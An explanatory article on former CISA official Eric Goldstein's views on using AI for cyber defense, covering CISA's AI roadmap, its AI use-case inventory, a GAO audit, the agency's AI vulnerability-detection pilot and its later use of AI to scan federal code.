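# Eric Goldstein on using AI for cyber defense at CISA

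## Who is Eric Goldstein, and what did he want AI to do for cyber defense?

Eric Goldstein is an American cybersecurity executive who led the cybersecurity division of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from February 2021 to June 2024. CISA is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power, water, finance and communications whose failure would seriously harm the country. In about his last year at the agency, Goldstein spoke several times about artificial intelligence (AI). He thought its two main uses in defense were detecting possible network intrusions and finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker could exploit. He also thought AI would make cybersecurity worse if developers and users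 neglected to secure the AI systems themselves.

His known views come from short remarks at conferences and to reporters, none of which include figures on how well AI performs. CISA or the White House wrote the longer documents on AI from his time in office.

### Career and work at CISA

Goldstein studied public policy and law at Georgetown University and practiced cybersecurity law before he entered government. He first worked at DHS from 2013 to 2017, according to CISA's archived biography, *Eric Goldstein*. He served in the National Protection and Programs Directorate, which later became CISA. There he advised on the resilience of federal networks, ran a partnerships branch and was senior counselor to the under secretary. He then headed cybersecurity policy, strategy and regulation at Goldman Sachs. He returned to government on February 19, 2021, as CISA's executive assistant director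 for cybersecurity.

The agency was still young, having been created in 2018 (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). It has much more authority over the government's networks than over private ones. CISA can issue emergency directives to federal civilian agencies, but it has relied mostly on advice and voluntary cooperation with power companies, water utilities and banks. An AI tool that works well for CISA's analysts therefore protects only part of what the agency is responsible for. The rest depends on what private operators buy and how they run it.

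Aspen Digital's profile *Eric Goldstein* credits him with CISA's first cybersecurity strategy and with driving the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are already using. In a LinkedIn post that Friedman (2024) quoted in *Personnel moves*, Goldstein wrote that CISA had "doubled in size" during his time there. The second Trump administration has since made sweeping cuts to the agency's staff and funding, according to Axios.

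The profile also credits him with driving Secure by Design, the program that did most to shape how CISA approached AI. Its principle is that manufacturers, not customers, should bear the main burden of making products secure. If a manufacturer sells every router with the same default password, each buyer has to know about the problem and change the password, and many will not. A manufacturer that follows Secure by Design gives each router its own password, which protects even buyers who never change it. CISA asks manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about their products' weaknesses, and treat security as a top business priority.

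### First remarks on AI, 2023

Goldstein's earliest statement on AI considered here was a warning about attackers. He spoke at an evening event on cybersecurity on April 26, 2023, and Axios' *Newsmakers talk ‘Cybersecurity in a New Era of Tech’ in San Francisco* (2023) printed part of what he said. He began with chess and Go, which he said AI plays in "fundamentally inhuman ways", making moves that grandmasters cannot understand until it has won. He thought an AI that attacks computer networks might similarly find attack paths that a human red team "just wouldn't think about", and he wondered how that would affect "our defensive model".

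A red team is made up of specialists who test an organization by trying to break in as an attacker would. The organization then fixes the weaknesses they used. This works as long as real attackers think roughly as the red team does. If an AI finds ways in that no person would consider, an organization can pass its tests and still be open to attack.

The analogy has limits. Chess and Go have fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. An intruder in a corporate network sees little of it at first and may lose all access after one mistake that alerts the defenders. Goldstein presented the idea as something he was still working through, and he did not claim that such attacks were happening.

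Two other speakers that evening were less concerned about new kinds of attacks. Phil Venables, then chief information security officer of Google Cloud, had seen only "early indicators" of AI-generated malware, though he expected more. He pointed out that defeating an attacker who has AI does not necessarily require AI, and he considered basic security controls more important. Rotem Iram, who runs the insurer At-Bay, observed that the great majority of breaches still follow the same few patterns. If they were right, an organization that had not yet installed its updates had little reason to worry about attack paths unlike those humans use.

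On October 17, 2023, Goldstein discussed forthcoming DHS guidance for critical infrastructure operators with a reporter at a FAIR Institute event. He said organizations were already using AI for business functions and "they want to know how to do it safely and ...". Mitchell (2023), in *CISA’s Goldstein highlights upcoming AI guidance for critical infrastructure*, reported that Goldstein expected the guidance to help companies ask their AI vendors the right questions. That fits the secure-by-design principle, since customers who know what to ask can push some of the work back to the maker.

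### Executive Order 14110

Thirteen days later, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions that it assigned to over 50 federal entities. Three provisions in the published text (Federal Register, 2023) matter most for Goldstein's division.

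The first required the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector to assess how the use of AI could make that sector more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The assessments were due within 90 days and at least once a year after that. The agencies sent them to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and CISA's director coordinated with the agencies on risks that affected more than one sector.

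In another provision, Biden gave DHS 180 days to complete a pilot project using AI, "such as large-language models", to help find and fix vulnerabilities in critical government software, systems and networks. (Large language models are AI models that can read and write prose and code after training on very large amounts of text.) The Defense Department had to do the same for national security systems. Each department then had to report to the president's national security adviser within 270 days on any vulnerabilities it had found and fixed and any lessons it had learned. CISA ran the DHS pilot, and its report was due at the White House on July 26, 2024, according to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, by which time Goldstein had left the agency.

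For the remaining, smaller task, the White House budget office had to coordinate with CISA to develop recommendations for federal agencies on outside testing of AI, including red teaming of generative AI. Here, a red team attacks the AI system itself, looking for inputs that make it fail or misbehave.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). CISA had already finished the pilot, but the revocation ended the order's requirement for yearly sector assessments.

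### The CISA roadmap

Two weeks after Biden signed the order, CISA (2023) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for 2023 and 2024. It is the best single account of what the agency wanted from AI while Goldstein ran its cybersecurity division, but it is an agency document, not a statement of his own views. Lisa Einstein had led CISA's AI work since 2023, according to the agency's later announcement that it had appointed her its first chief AI officer. CyberScoop's *CISA roadmap seeks to protect critical infrastructure from AI* covered the release and quoted two officials, CISA director Jen Easterly and Homeland Security secretary Alejandro Mayorkas.

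The agency set itself three aims: to promote the use of AI for cybersecurity, to protect AI systems from cyberattack, and to deter attackers from using AI against critical infrastructure. It divided the work into five "lines of effort":

1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work, within the laws on procurement, privacy and civil rights.
2. Help federal agencies, companies and state and local governments adopt AI that is secure by design, through guidance on building, buying, testing and running it.
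3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI, partly through a new group, JCDC.AI, inside the program in which CISA plans joint operations with industry.
4. Work with the rest of the US government, with other countries and with the public on AI security.
5. Hire people who know AI, and train existing staff in its legal and ethical side as well as its technical side.

Most of this concerns securing other people's AI. The plans for using AI as a defensive tool are in the first line of effort, mainly in objectives 1.2 and 1.6. Under objective 1.2, CISA committed to building an inventory of its AI uses so that it could review them and decide which to pursue. A December 2020 order already required federal agencies to keep such inventories, and CISA's public entries are part of the DHS inventory. Under objective 1.6, CISA committed to exploring AI for cyber defense, including for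 detecting vulnerabilities in critical government software, systems and networks. The wording closely follows that of the pilot in Biden's order, but the order covered both finding and fixing flaws, while objective 1.6 mentions only detection.

CISA hoped that AI would help its network defenders deal with threats to critical networks "before damaging intrusions occur". But it chose a much weaker measure of success, an increase in responsible uses of AI tools across the agency's workflows. CISA could meet that measure by adopting more tools, even if they caught no intruders. In the same document, the agency acknowledged that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find and promised more specific ones in its annual operating plans.

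CISA's approach to AI security started from the fact that AI is software. Earlier generations of software had reached the market without enough security and left customers to cope, and CISA saw the same thing beginning to happen with AI. It brought AI into its Secure by Design program and applied the practices that security engineers already knew, with some additions for attacks specific to machine learning, such as tampering with the data that a model learns from.

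### From the winter summit to his departure

Goldstein made much the same argument at the Cyber Initiatives Group Winter Summit, held while agencies were starting work on the order. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported his remarks in an undated article that treats the order as new, which suggests the summit took place in the winter of 2023–24. He warned that AI was developing so quickly that people might "unlearn some of the lessons" of recent decades about writing and deploying software securely. He wanted "a greater level of scrutiny, security, and control" for AI, although some people had suggested looser security standards.

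He picked out three parts of the order as especially important to CISA: its role in coordinating the sector risk assessments, using AI to detect vulnerabilities on federal networks faster, and guidance on red teaming for AI systems. Only the second is about AI as a tool for defenders, while the other two are about harm done by or to AI systems. The rest of his remarks that day also covered both the uses and the risks of AI, and he called the advantage it gave defenders "very fragile".

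Goldstein supported the other defensive use, anomaly detection, in a video that FedScoop's *CISA’s Eric Goldstein on why collaboration is key to cyber resilience* presents with a short summary. FedScoop doesn't give the video's date or occasion, but the most likely occasion is the Elastic Public Sector Summit 2024, where a news photographer photographed Goldstein on stage. In FedScoop's paraphrase, he discussed the importance of using AI in the public sector to identify anomalies and strengthen cyber defense, and stressed that agencies needed safe and secure AI tools to keep pace with the threats.

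Anomaly detection means flagging activity that departs from a learned or defined pattern of normal behavior, so that an analyst can check it. For example, an employee's account that normally opens a few documents a day might copy thousands of files at three in the morning. The method appeals to defenders because it does not depend on having seen a particular attack before. It partly addresses the worry Goldstein raised in San Francisco, because an intruder who takes a route nobody imagined may still behave oddly once inside. But an intruder can also take care to look normal, and plenty of odd behavior is innocent. Goldstein's request for secure tools also has a practical basis, because a system that watches a whole network needs access to a lot of sensitive data. An attacker who takes over the system can see much of what the defenders see.

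In May 2024, CyberScoop's *Top CISA official Eric Goldstein to depart agency next month* reported that Goldstein would leave in June and quoted Easterly's praise of him for having "shifted the balance toward building technology that is secure by design". In an interview for CyberScoop's *Departing top CISA official reflects on nearly four years*, Goldstein named three achievements: a better understanding of cyber risk, closer operational work with industry, and Secure by Design, which he believed had changed the outlook of the field. He listed the secure development and deployment of AI as work CISA still had to complete, along with a new rule that would require critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents.

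In that interview, Goldstein urged "humility in our ability to project and forecast changes" in technology and threats, a lesson that applies to all his earlier predictions about AI. His example was the unpredictable cyber threats from Russia's conflict with Ukraine.

On June 13, 2024, in Goldstein's last weeks at CISA, the agency held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on responding to AI security incidents, an event listed on CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page. He then joined the bank Capital One, where he is managing vice president and head of cyber risk and his responsibilities include AI risk, according to Aspen Digital. There are no known public statements by him about AI since June 2024.

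## What AI was CISA using, and how did it work?

CISA's public record shows little AI in operation while Goldstein ran its cybersecurity division. Of the agency's twelve entries in the DHS AI use case inventory, only two were in operation, and both were part of a service for sharing threat information. Software for spotting anomalies on federal networks, one of his two main hopes for AI, was still at the first stage of development. It was in operation by December 2024, six months after he left.

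### Two versions of the inventory

The twelve entries come from an archived copy of DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*. The copy is dated December 16, 2024, when DHS replaced it with a new version, but its contents are older. DHS's first inventory, from 2022, had only two cybersecurity entries, according to *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*, a 2024 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. DHS published one more annual inventory, in 2023, before the December 2024 version, so the archived copy is most likely the 2023 inventory, perhaps with later additions.

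Ten of the twelve tools were at "initiation", the first stage of development, but DHS described several of them in the present tense, as if analysts already had them. For example, DHS wrote in the entry on cyber incident reports that specialists "utilize advanced automation tools" to process what they receive. By December 2024, CISA was describing the same work as research on prototypes that "could increase" the accuracy of the data analysts see.

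CISA (2024) published its own explanation of the new version. *CISA Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* lists seven active uses, three of them in operation.

| Entry in the earlier list | Position in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Detection of personal information (in operation) | Still in operation |
| Scoring of threat indicators (in operation) | Still in operation, under the name "confidence scoring" |
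| Network anomaly alerting; alerting models for security logs (both at initiation) | A single entry for network anomaly detection, in operation |
| Anomaly alerting for critical infrastructure (initiation) | Still at initiation, under a new name |
| Malware reverse engineering (initiation) | Still at initiation |
| Forensic investigation; correlation of threat feeds; vulnerability reporting (all at initiation) | Ideas under evaluation, no longer active uses |
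| Incident reporting; AI security and robustness (both at initiation) | Research, no longer active uses |
| Operational Activities Explorer (initiation) | Absent, with no reason given |
| No entry | CISAChat, which searches and summarizes internal documents (being put into service) |
| No entry | Drafting summaries of CISA publications (initiation) |

Most of the changes followed from new rules on what counts as an AI use, which the White House budget office issued in March 2024. In *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024), the department's chief AI officer, explained that earlier inventories had included ideas never put into practice and some technologies that were not AI. DHS also merged entries that used very similar technology for similar work, such as CISA's two anomaly tools. The shorter list therefore does not mean that CISA was giving up on AI. DHS as a whole went from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active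 ones in 2024.

The number of AI uses listed for CISA varies from page to page. *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2024) lists 15, apparently because it includes inactive ones. Twelve old entries plus three new ones make 15, so the Operational Activities Explorer is probably among them. It was meant to be a dashboard for CISA's operations center that would recommend how to respond to events as they happened.

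All these counts leave out some AI because the inventory excludes intelligence work, national security systems, most research, and ordinary commercial products that an agency uses unmodified for routine tasks. CISA mentioned a few commercial products that contain AI, including software for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) that uses generative AI to suggest fixes.

### How network anomaly detection works

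The merged entry is the closest match to what Goldstein had in mind when he spoke about anomalies. It works roughly as follows:

1. Sensors known as Einstein monitor traffic to and from the networks of participating federal agencies. They produce terabytes of logs a day, far more than people could read.
2. Software brings together related records from different parts of the data, a job that analysts previously did by hand.
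3. Unsupervised machine learning searches the data for patterns and for activity that departs from them. "Unsupervised" means that nobody has labeled the records as malicious or harmless beforehand.
4. The results appear in an interface next to the output of rules that people wrote.
5. Analysts query the data further, choose which alerts to look at first and decide which to investigate.

CISA does not name the learning algorithm. A common approach is to build a statistical model of normal traffic and score each new record by how much it differs from the model. Suppose a payroll server usually exchanges small amounts of data with six other machines during office hours. If it sends several gigabytes to an unfamiliar address on a Sunday, it gets a high score, even though no one wrote a rule for that case.

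Unlabeled data suits this task because confirmed attacks are too rare to provide many labeled examples. But if an intruder was already in the network when the model learned what normal traffic looks like, the model may treat the intruder's activity as normal.

Hand-written rules have the opposite strengths. A rule that flags any contact with a server known to control malware catches that contact every time and seldom raises a false alarm, but it misses the attacker who moves to another server. DHS called such alerts common "but not comprehensive" and presented machine learning as an addition to them.

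### Why analysts check the alerts

CISA's account of the tool includes no error rates, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a network produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones (0.1% of 9,999,900), so only about 1% of its alerts are real.

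Even with both error rates this low, 99 out of 100 alerts are false. Harmless events outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one, so flagging even a tiny fraction of the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than true ones.

Even a perfect detection rate would add only one true alert a day, and about 99% of alerts would still be false. Lowering the false alarm rate helps far more. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alerts a day, and 9% of all alerts would be real. At 0.001%, about half would be real.

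Letting the original detector act on its own would be reckless. If it blocked every connection it flagged, it would cut off about 10,000 harmless ones a day, some of which an agency would need for its work. Checking a day's alerts by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 840 hours, or full shifts for 105 people. The fifth step matters so much because analysts need to choose which alerts to look at, and good software helps them do that.

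A team can usually reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the detector flags an event, but the detector will then miss more attacks. This can be worthwhile because an intrusion often leaves many traces, and an analyst who finds one can look for the rest. Combining different kinds of evidence can also reduce false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 0.1% of harmless events, only about one harmless event in a million will trip both, or ten a day in this example. Real checks are rarely so independent, though, since the same overnight backup may trip both.

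### The other security tools

CyberSentry, CISA's monitoring program for critical infrastructure, uses the same kind of learning, but only on the networks of companies and utilities that choose to take part. CISA's analysts see the results on a dashboard. The data cover both office computers and the industrial control systems that run physical equipment, so a strange command to a pump could matter as much as a strange login. The AI part of the program was still at the initiation stage in December 2024.

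Federal agencies and infrastructure operators also send CISA samples of malware. Analysts take these apart to learn how they work and, for example, which servers the attacker uses to control infected machines. This manual work is slow, so CISA wanted to use deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, to help analysts understand each sample and warn other organizations sooner. This tool was also at the initiation stage.

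The two tools that both lists show in operation are part of Automated Indicator Sharing, a service through which organizations exchange technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address, in real time. One tool gives each submission a confidence score using a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final score. One question is whether CISA's analysts have already seen or verified the technical details. Analysts use the score to decide what to review first, and organizations that receive the submission also get its score.

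The other tool protects privacy. A company that reports a malicious email might accidentally include the name and address of the employee who received it. Language-processing software flags possible personal information. An analyst then confirms or rejects each finding and removes any personal information that isn't needed. The system learns from those corrections.

This privacy tool produced too many alerts in practice. GAO found that staff at first reviewed every submission that might contain personal information, but the volume became too great. CISA changed the rules so that a submission went to an analyst only if it appeared to contain more than one type of personal information. That reduced false alarms, but analysts no longer received submissions in which the only personal information was, for example, a single name.

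### The Government Accountability Office audit

GAO published its audit in February 2024, while Goldstein was still in office. The audit covered the 2022 inventory, which had two cybersecurity entries, the confidence scoring tool and the personal information tool. GAO's first finding was that the scoring tool might not be AI. In July 2023, after a series of interviews, CISA staff told the auditors that they had not developed or implemented it as AI. The DHS technology office had listed it because it met the broad definition in the December 2020 order on inventories, and CISA's staff did not know how to have it removed.

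The dispute is partly about definitions. People can write a decision tree by hand, or an algorithm can learn one from data, and many specialists would call only the learned kind AI. CISA does not specify which kind it has. It kept the tool on the December 2024 list and began calling it "AI-driven", although its staff had told GAO that it was not AI. If the staff were right, the only AI in operation on the earlier list was a privacy filter, which does not detect attackers.

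GAO thought the entry cast doubt on the reliability of the whole inventory. DHS checked submissions against some criteria, such as whether a use was sensitive, but it relied on its agencies to decide what was AI.

The auditors then tested CISA's management of the personal information tool against 11 practices for accountable use of AI. CISA had fully carried out four: consulting the people and organizations affected, setting technical specifications, complying with the law and arranging human supervision. It had partly carried out five others. For example, it measured the tool's accuracy but not its speed, although fast sharing was one of the tool's goals, and its monitoring plan covered the sharing service without mentioning the tool.

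CISA had not carried out two of the practices at all, and both concerned data. It had no record of where the data used to develop the tool came from, and its officials knew of no assessment of whether those data were reliable. The people involved had left, and the agency kept records for only three years. Officials thought the data might have included made-up names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. They considered the data adequate but had no evidence of this to show the auditors.

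DHS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, and GAO later marked every one as implemented. According to GAO's follow-up, by September 2024 CISA had begun tracking the rate of false detections and the time from detection to sharing. In October, DHS wrote new inventory guidance that made a manager in each of its agencies responsible for accuracy. CISA wrote testing procedures that month and a monitoring plan in December, and in January 2025 it documented staff roles, data sources and data reliability. The new document on sources traces the information that partners now send to the tool, which may be the best CISA could do once the original records were gone.

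These fixes mostly concern a tool that checks text for personal details. The budget office required extra testing and monitoring only for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and CISA put none of its seven active uses in that category. So neither GAO's review nor those requirements covered its network anomaly detector, which matters much more to defense.

### Triage and the inventory since 2025

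CISA has since become more enthusiastic about using AI in its own operations. In November 2025 its chief information officer, Bob Costello, said the agency had first used AI for back-office work and document summaries, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Looks to Expand AI Use to Speed Testing, Streamline Security*. It had also worked with suppliers to turn on AI features in their products that help staff hunt for threats and write database queries. Security products often have their own query languages, and AI help with writing queries means analysts don't have to master them all. Costello next wanted to try using AI to speed up penetration testing and show the paths an attacker could take through a network.

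CISA's biggest gains from AI automation by May 2026 were "by far" in security operations, officials said in CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026). Tammy Barbour, the acting chief of application management, said automation let analysts sort alerts very quickly and focus on "what matters versus the noise". Sorting alerts is the right thing to improve if most of them are false, but Barbour gave no figures for false alarms, missed intrusions or time saved. She was also speaking at an event named for UiPath, which sells automation software.

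Barbour also said that CISA was "still kind of in our infancy". Old systems, established ways of working and the staff's attachment to spreadsheets were holding it back. Lauren Wind, the acting deputy chief technology officer, added that automation was much harder for an organization that had not worked out how to structure its data, and that rules for governing AI had to come first. Wind thought CISA was doing fairly well with generative AI but, like others in government, was still catching up with industry on AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision.

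Faster triage has become more important as the agency has shrunk. Axios reported in May 2026 that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. If analysts left at the same rate as everyone else, each remaining analyst would have about 50% more alerts to check.

DHS released its next full inventory on January 28, 2026. Law enforcement was the most common use, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which draws on the budget office's data, counts 238 DHS entries in that edition. Across the 41 agencies that reported, only 53 of 3,611 systems were for cybersecurity.

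DHS updated its inventory again in July 2026, months after an April deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) described changes to tools for immigration, border control, airport screening and sea rescue, but no changes at CISA.

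## Did AI find software flaws better than existing tools?

The AI products that CISA tested in late 2023 and early 2024 could not replace its existing tools for finding vulnerabilities. They worked best alongside those tools, and some helped little given the time analysts spent learning to use them. AI models have since become far better at finding vulnerabilities, and by July 2026 CISA was reportedly using one to search government code for flaws. Dealing with all the flaws such models find may now be harder than finding them.

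### How people find flaws without AI

The most common tool is a vulnerability scanner. It probes the machines on a network, identifies the programs and versions they run, and compares these with a list of known flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which CISA sponsors, published 40,000 entries in 2024, according to a CISA official in CyberScoop's *AI can help track an ever-growing body of vulnerabilities, CISA official says* (2025). Scanners are fast and consistent, but they mostly miss flaws that nobody has reported yet.

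Code analysis programs can find new flaws by searching source code for dangerous patterns, such as text from a web form that goes straight into a database command. Another method, fuzzing, feeds malformed input to a running program until something crashes. Neither reliably finds flaws that depend on what the software is supposed to do. For example, a benefits website might let any logged-in user open another person's file by changing a number in the web address, because the code doesn't check that the file belongs to the user. Every line of that code may be valid, and nothing crashes.

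A human tester would probably try changing the number. Manual testing catches many flaws that automated tools miss, but it is slow and depends on scarce experts.

An LLM can do some of what the human tester does. It reads the code along with the comments, names and documentation, and can infer from them who should see the file. It can also explain the problem and propose a fix. But it may report a flaw that does not exist, with a convincing explanation, and may give different answers about the same code on different runs.

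### The CISA pilot

CISA ran a pilot to test whether detection products that used AI, including LLMs, found vulnerabilities more effectively than products that didn't. Goldstein led the cybersecurity division during the pilot but had left by the time the report reached the White House in July 2024.

According to CISA's public fact sheet, the task had to have a clear, testable definition of accuracy, and the AI had to fit into a service that CISA already offered. The team concentrated on newer kinds of products, such as those built on LLMs, and considered only products available by December 31, 2023.

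CISA used the tools in security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment. Testing on real networks shows how a tool performs under actual conditions, but testers can't count the flaws it missed because they don't know how many exist. In a controlled environment, they can plant flaws and count the misses, although planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

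CISA's main finding was that AI worked best when "supplementing and enhancing" existing tools. A tool can be worth adding even if it performs worse than the one an agency already has. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and a conventional scanner finds 80 of them while an AI tool finds 70. An agency that replaced the scanner with the AI tool would find ten fewer flaws. But if the scanner missed ten of the flaws the AI tool found, the agency would find 90 by using both.

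The agency also found that analysts sometimes needed substantial time to learn a new tool, and that the improvement could be negligible. This matters for a small team because learning a tool leaves less time for testing networks.

Finally, some AI tools were unpredictable in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. When a conventional scanner raises a false alarm, an engineer can usually find and correct the rule responsible. An LLM has no single rule to correct, and rewording a request can change the result.

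CISA's fact sheet omits the detection rates, the names and number of products tested, and the number of flaws they found, so the public cannot tell how large the differences were between AI and existing tools. Two of its three findings apply only "in some cases", which could mean one product in ten or nine in ten. The findings cover only detection, although Biden's order also asked for help with fixing flaws.

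The cutoff date of late 2023 also limits the findings. ChatGPT had been public for only 13 months by the end of that year, so security companies had had little time to build products around LLMs. CISA noted that AI tools were "improving constantly" and planned to keep testing them.

### Goldstein and exaggerated claims

Goldstein's comments sounded more hopeful than the pilot's findings. In an episode of Forcepoint's podcast *Secure Our World* recorded around mid-September 2023, he said security products were already using AI in "really meaningful, impactful ways". He also said AI was "maybe the only way to address that problem at a real scale", referring to products with insecure code.

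Goldstein discussed the subject again at an event that probably took place on December 1, 2023. CyberScoop's *CISA’s Goldstein wants to ditch ‘patch faster, fix faster’ model* reported that he hoped AI would speed up both finding and fixing flaws in legacy code, meaning old code still in use, and help programmers write secure code. But he also called "patch faster, fix faster" a "failed model". He argued that school districts, water utilities and small businesses could not keep winning a race against capable attackers, so technology companies had to sell them safer products.

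This was again the secure-by-design argument, which implies that AI helps most when manufacturers use it to find flaws before selling a product.

Goldstein does not directly warn about exaggerated claims for AI in any of the remarks cited here, though he may have done so elsewhere, for instance in testimony to Congress. In the podcast he was more worried that people would underestimate AI's risks through "a failure of imagination". His San Francisco comment about AI's unpredictability concerned AI as an attacker, not unreliable security products. In his CyberScoop interview, his parting call for humility in forecasting was a lesson from the war in Ukraine.

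Jeff Greene, who ran cybersecurity programs at the Aspen Institute, did give such a warning at a conference session that GovExec (2023) transcribed. He compared the excitement about generative AI to earlier hopes for blockchain and said he would hesitate to buy anything a seller called "truly revolutionary".

Lisa Einstein, CISA's chief AI officer, and Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spoke at a security conference in August 2024. *CISA, DARPA officials see cyber advantages among the risks* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that they discussed AI's benefits and concerns about a "rush to market" with products that nobody had fully vetted for security weaknesses. Those concerns are about whether AI products are safe to use, not whether they find as many flaws as their makers claim.

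CISA director Jen Easterly remained enthusiastic about AI after the pilot. Two weeks after the report went to the White House, she endorsed using AI to root out vulnerabilities, Mitchell (2024) reported in *Top U.S. cyber officials embrace AI for hunting system vulnerabilities*.

### Mythos and federal code

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April some other government agencies were using the model but CISA had no access. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA gained full access in June, though without clear guidance from the White House.

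On July 6, three unnamed people told Reuters that CISA was using Mythos to scan government code repositories for flaws that could let in spies and criminals. Insurance Journal ran the story as *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). One of the three said the scanning was being done by CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which carries out security assessments and hacking exercises across government. Two said the scans had already found many vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had scanned or how serious the flaws were, and CISA did not confirm the work.

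To answer the question CISA asked in its pilot, someone would need to run Mythos and conventional tools on the same code and compare what each found, missed and wrongly reported; a large number of findings is not enough. CISA is not known to have published such a comparison.

Even so, Mythos very probably finds flaws that older tools miss. Google told Congress in June 2026 that it and several other companies had confirmed AI's potential to discover vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). AI may also review code faster. In *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Tarre (2026) that he had seen federal code that had gone a decade without a serious review, and estimated that a model like Mythos could cover it "in hours instead of months".

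### Checking, ranking and repairing flaws

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it or blocks access to it. An engineer has to confirm that the flaw is real and that an attacker could reach it, then write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything else, and get it installed on every affected machine.

Suppose a team can check and repair 50 flaws a week. If its tools find 40 a week, the team keeps up, and better detection would make the system safer. If a new AI model finds 400 a week, the backlog grows by 350 a week, and finding more flaws achieves very little. Ranking the flaws by danger becomes much more valuable. If 20 of the 400 are dangerous, a team that ranks them well can repair all 20 in the first week, while a team that takes them in random order will repair two or three.

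Ranking flaws is difficult because how dangerous a flaw is depends on more than the code. Chris Traynor, a penetration tester at Black Hills Information Security, told Tarre that most flaws found in code review are exploitable only under very specific conditions. He expected AI to find new flaws that were too complex for older tools, along with a lot of output that nobody could act on. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security testing company BreachLock, gave the example of a flaw in code that no program uses, on a part of the network that no one can reach. A similar flaw in a login system could be an emergency.

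HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* makes this point most strongly: "The constraint isn't finding vulnerabilities anymore." HackerOne sells help with handling vulnerability reports, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as BreachLock does. But recent federal policy is based on much the same view.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It largely assumes that AI is useful, whereas Biden's order had called for a test. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs CISA to expand AI-enabled defenses and make it easier for federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators to get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the sort of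 organizations that Goldstein thought could not keep up alone. It also calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the results, decide which repairs should come first and help distribute patches.

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, launched in July. The White House (2026) said it had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities from across industries, but gave no figures. One purpose is to reduce duplicate scanning. If ten banks use the same software, one confirmed report can spare the other nine the work of finding and checking the flaw. But participation is voluntary, and GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share their findings. Companies have reason to be careful, since a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

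CISA's new rules on patching came out on June 10, as Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order that federal civilian agencies must follow. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack on those who haven't installed it. Agencies must repair high-risk flaws quickly and may put off lower-risk ones. They judge the risk by four factors:

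- whether the affected system is exposed to attackers
- whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which Goldstein helped drive
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- how much damage or control a successful attack would give them.

Agencies previously treated every flaw in the catalog as having the same deadline, according to the security company Tenable. In designated cases, they must now also check whether an attacker got in before they installed the patch, because patching does not remove an intruder. The directive still relies on faster patching, which Goldstein had called a failed model, but it focuses on the flaws most likely to do harm.

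AI can also help with repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product that scans code and reports each flaw's type, with ratings for confidence and severity. It also suggests a fix for a person to review. This could save engineers a lot of work on code their own organization controls. But if the flaw is in a commercial product, an agency usually has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. It's not publicly known how much of the code CISA is scanning came from outside vendors.

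Smalley reports in *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week* that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said federal networks still contain devices that are no longer supported. An AI model can find a flaw in such a device, but the device will never get a patch, so the agency may have to buy a replacement.

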